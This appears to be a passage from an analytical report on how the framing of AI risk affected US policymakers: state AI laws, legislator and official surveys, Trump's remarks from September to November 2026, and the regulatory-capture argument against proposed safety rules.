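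People who used #AI in 2018 were probably a poor sample of voters. Many would have been enthusiasts or people selling something, which may be why innovation was the most common of the three frames in their posts. The method also can't rule out that an outside event set everyone talking in the same week, and a second analysis that let all three groups influence one another left the *Times* effect uncertain. Most importantly, the data end three years before ChatGPT, and Schiff did not measure an extinction frame. Nobody has repeated the analysis for the autumn of 2026.

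*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) finds that after the alarm over "existential threats" in early 2023, the British government changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. The AI Safety Summit that November fits this account. The study covers only one country's policy, so it can't show what ministers would have done if they had received the same expert advice without the headlines.

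### How AI became partisan in state legislatures

How a sponsor frames a bill can determine whether it passes with both parties' votes. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff used votes, testimony and speeches to follow AI laws through three state legislatures between 2019 and 2022.

| Law | Problem its supporters stressed | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019: software that assesses defendants before trial | Racial bias at first, then secrecy | Unanimous |
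| Illinois 2019: AI that analyses video job interviews | Consent and privacy | Both parties in favour |
| Illinois 2021: employers must report applicants' race | Racial bias | Some Republicans against |
| Colorado 2021: AI in insurance pricing | Discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado 2022: facial recognition in policing and schools | Discrimination among several problems | Republicans divided |

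The change of frame is clearest in Idaho. Supporters first told a House committee that the software could bring racial bias into decisions about releasing defendants. One legislator denied that such bias existed, and a defence lawyer called it theoretical compared with the unfairness of the existing bail system. The bill's sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, then argued that nobody could see how the software weighed its factors and that "we need to see inside the black box". Legislators removed the requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept the requirement for public access, and passed the bill unanimously.

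The new frame came with a weaker law, so it is hard to say whether the frame or the weaker law won over the doubters. Comparing the two Illinois laws raises the same problem, because telling applicants about AI is a lighter burden than reporting their race to the state. Jacobson and colleagues recognise this, and suggest that early agreement on light rules may have been a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans could accept a notice requirement because it implicitly approved the use of AI, and Democrats could accept it as a first step towards stronger rules.

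The researchers also surveyed 129 legislators from 44 states in the winter of 2021–22. The parties agreed on general statements. Given two views, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans picked the one that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern over the one that its benefits were tremendous and its risks manageable. The parties disagreed on questions tied to older disputes. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Similarly, 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans supported formal government regulation.

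Only about 2% of the invited legislators took part, and they probably cared more about AI than their colleagues. The sample included roughly 43 Democrats, so a figure for that party could be off by 15 points by chance. An error that large could explain the gap over social and ethical risks, but not the gap over policing.

Jacobson and colleagues studied only laws that passed, so their study doesn't show how often a partisan frame killed a bill. Still, the pattern may also apply to extinction warnings. Loss of control over AI is a new problem that neither party owned before 2026, like the black box in Idaho. A frame of that kind should attract both parties more easily than one about race or policing, as long as party leaders don't take sides on it, but President Trump did so on 14 September.

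### What officials think, and what they think voters want

Local US officials became much more supportive of regulating AI as it became widely known. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports that support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% in a 2022 survey of 524 elected county, city and township officials to 74% in a 2023 survey of 504. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

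| Share who agreed that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* found that the gap between Democrats and Republicans halved between its two surveys, from 32 points to 16. News coverage may have contributed, since the second survey came just after the first wave of extinction warnings, but so may the officials' own use of chatbots. Officials from both parties expected fairly similar effects from AI and disagreed more about what to do. A frame that changes how officials see the danger may therefore not change their disagreement over remedies.

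Among the officials, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. Such officials may depend heavily on whoever first explains AI to them.

In the Punchbowl News survey of senior congressional staff in April 2026, only 7% of Democratic staff and 5% of Republican staff expected AI and data centres to be among voters' top three issues, while 14% of all staff named energy and 37% named health care. Aides who expect this will see little electoral reward in an AI bill, however much news coverage AI gets. Their guess was fairly accurate, to judge by how few voters named AI in the autumn.

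The perceived-opinion route was therefore probably weak that spring. The staff answered the poll before the break-in, the September coverage and the votes on data centres, so the route may have grown stronger since. Repeating the poll would show whether any of these events changed their view of public opinion.

### From "hoax" to "I don't mind guardrails"

Trump's remarks between September and November 2026 are the most prominent case of a policymaker who seemed to change his frame.

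| Date | What Trump said | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September | AI should not slow down, but some guardrails were acceptable | Dario Amodei had published his call for a slowdown the day before |
| 14 September | The danger to humanity was a "HOAX" | The warnings led the television news |
| 4 October | He announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence | Polls had found wide public support for safety rules |
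| 8 November | "I don't mind guardrails" | Republicans had lost ground in the midterms on 3 November |
| 19 November | AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but "we oppose any form of robust regulation" | He had discussed AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, that month |

As the first row shows, Trump's November remark was partly a return to an earlier position rather than a complete conversion. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reported that, a day before he called the danger a hoax, Trump was not against some guardrails.

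In his posts of 14 September, Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic. Basu points out that he grouped the warnings with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments, which gave his supporters a familiar way to think about a new subject. His allies were already describing the panic as manufactured. David Sacks, who advises him on AI, had described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. The week before Trump's posts, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election. Trump seems to have taken the frame from these allies, although he had been calling things hoaxes for a decade and could have used the word without their help.

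Trump gave the November interview to CBS's *60 Minutes* after the Republican losses (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). The interviewer asked whether the country should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. Trump answered that the risks were manageable and that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). He did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He named no safeguards, and eleven days later he told foreign leaders that he opposed robust regulation (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026).

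He had softened his framing far more than his policy. He went from blaming the Democrats for the panic to offering to work with them, but his condition had not changed. In September he wrote that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI, and in November he still gave China as his reason for keeping rules light.

### Coverage against the other causes

The news coverage peaked in mid-September, and Trump's immediate response was to reject the warnings. If they influenced him directly, they did so slowly or by provoking him. Other explanations fit the dates at least as well.

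By October, most Americans disapproved of the president's handling of AI. He softened his tone five days after the midterms, in which voters sided against data centres in almost every local contest. But hardly anyone said AI had decided their vote, so his advisers had stronger reasons to worry about prices and the war in Iran. His offer to work with Democrats on AI may have been a small part of a general response to defeat.

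**Security incidents.** The Hugging Face break-in in July was one of Amodei's reasons for a slowdown. It can't by itself explain a change between September and November, because Trump knew or could have known about it when he wrote the "hoax" posts, but it may explain why the subject did not go away. Trump's government was already acting on AI before the break-in and the September coverage, since he had signed an order on AI in June, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

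Executives on both sides lobbied Trump. Sam Altman, who backed a slowdown, met him in Dallas the week before the posts. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, took a call from Trump on stage on 14 September and agreed with him that there was too much alarm. Because such meetings are mostly private, lobbying is the hardest cause to measure and easy to exaggerate.

**Talks with China.** The United States announced a dialogue with China on AI after a summit in September (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Rules that bind both countries would address his main objection to rules, so the talks would explain why he began to speak of guardrails while still opposing domestic regulation.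 This explanation fits the whole sequence better than the others, but it rests on his public statements, and he may have sought the talks partly because the warnings worried him.

Ten weeks of one president's remarks aren't enough to separate these causes, but later events could help. If China is the main obstacle, Trump should become more willing to accept domestic rules once a joint agreement exists. If he was mainly reacting to the election, his interest should fade as the midterms recede, whatever China does.

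### The regulatory-capture argument

Sacks called Amodei's September essay a bid for regulatory capture and used the same phrase for a more detailed plan in November, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In that plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

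In this argument, the marketing frame becomes a reason to vote against a safety rule. Much of the cost of obeying such a rule is the same for every company. If a compulsory test costs $10 million, a firm with revenue of $50 billion will spend 0.02% of it on the test, while a firm with revenue of $20 million will spend half. Large companies can therefore gain from a rule that costs them money, because it takes a larger share of their smaller rivals' revenue. A lawmaker who accepts this can oppose the rule without denying that AI is dangerous.

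In September, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". This contradicts Sacks's claim that the rules would help the companies beat competitors, because the same rules can't both ruin the companies and give them an advantage. Both claims are reasons to vote against the rules, which may be why the contradiction did the two men little political harm.

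Idaho's law is a real case of industry-friendly regulation. The director of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, helped draft the bill and testified for it. Software that helps courts release defendants without bail threatens those companies' business, so they had an obvious interest in making it harder to use. But a self-interested backer did not make it a bad law, because it gave defendants a way to see how the software had assessed them.

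The charge that Amodei's plan amounts to regulatory capture has to be judged measure by measure. Testing costs fall most heavily on smaller companies, unless the law exempts them. A compulsory wait before using a strong new model to build the next one would mainly slow the leaders, including Anthropic. Government power to block training could protect the leaders from a newcomer or stop the leaders themselves, depending on who holds that power. Legislators can set thresholds that exempt small firms, which would weaken the capture argument but would not address other objections to the rules.

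The state campaigns also cast doubt on the idea that the industry as a whole wants regulation, since the political money Axios describes was being spent to defeat candidates who supported tougher rules. One company may hope to gain from a law that others are paying to stop. A legislator would need to ask which companies want which clause, though "the industry wants this" is a convenient shortcut when she has little time.
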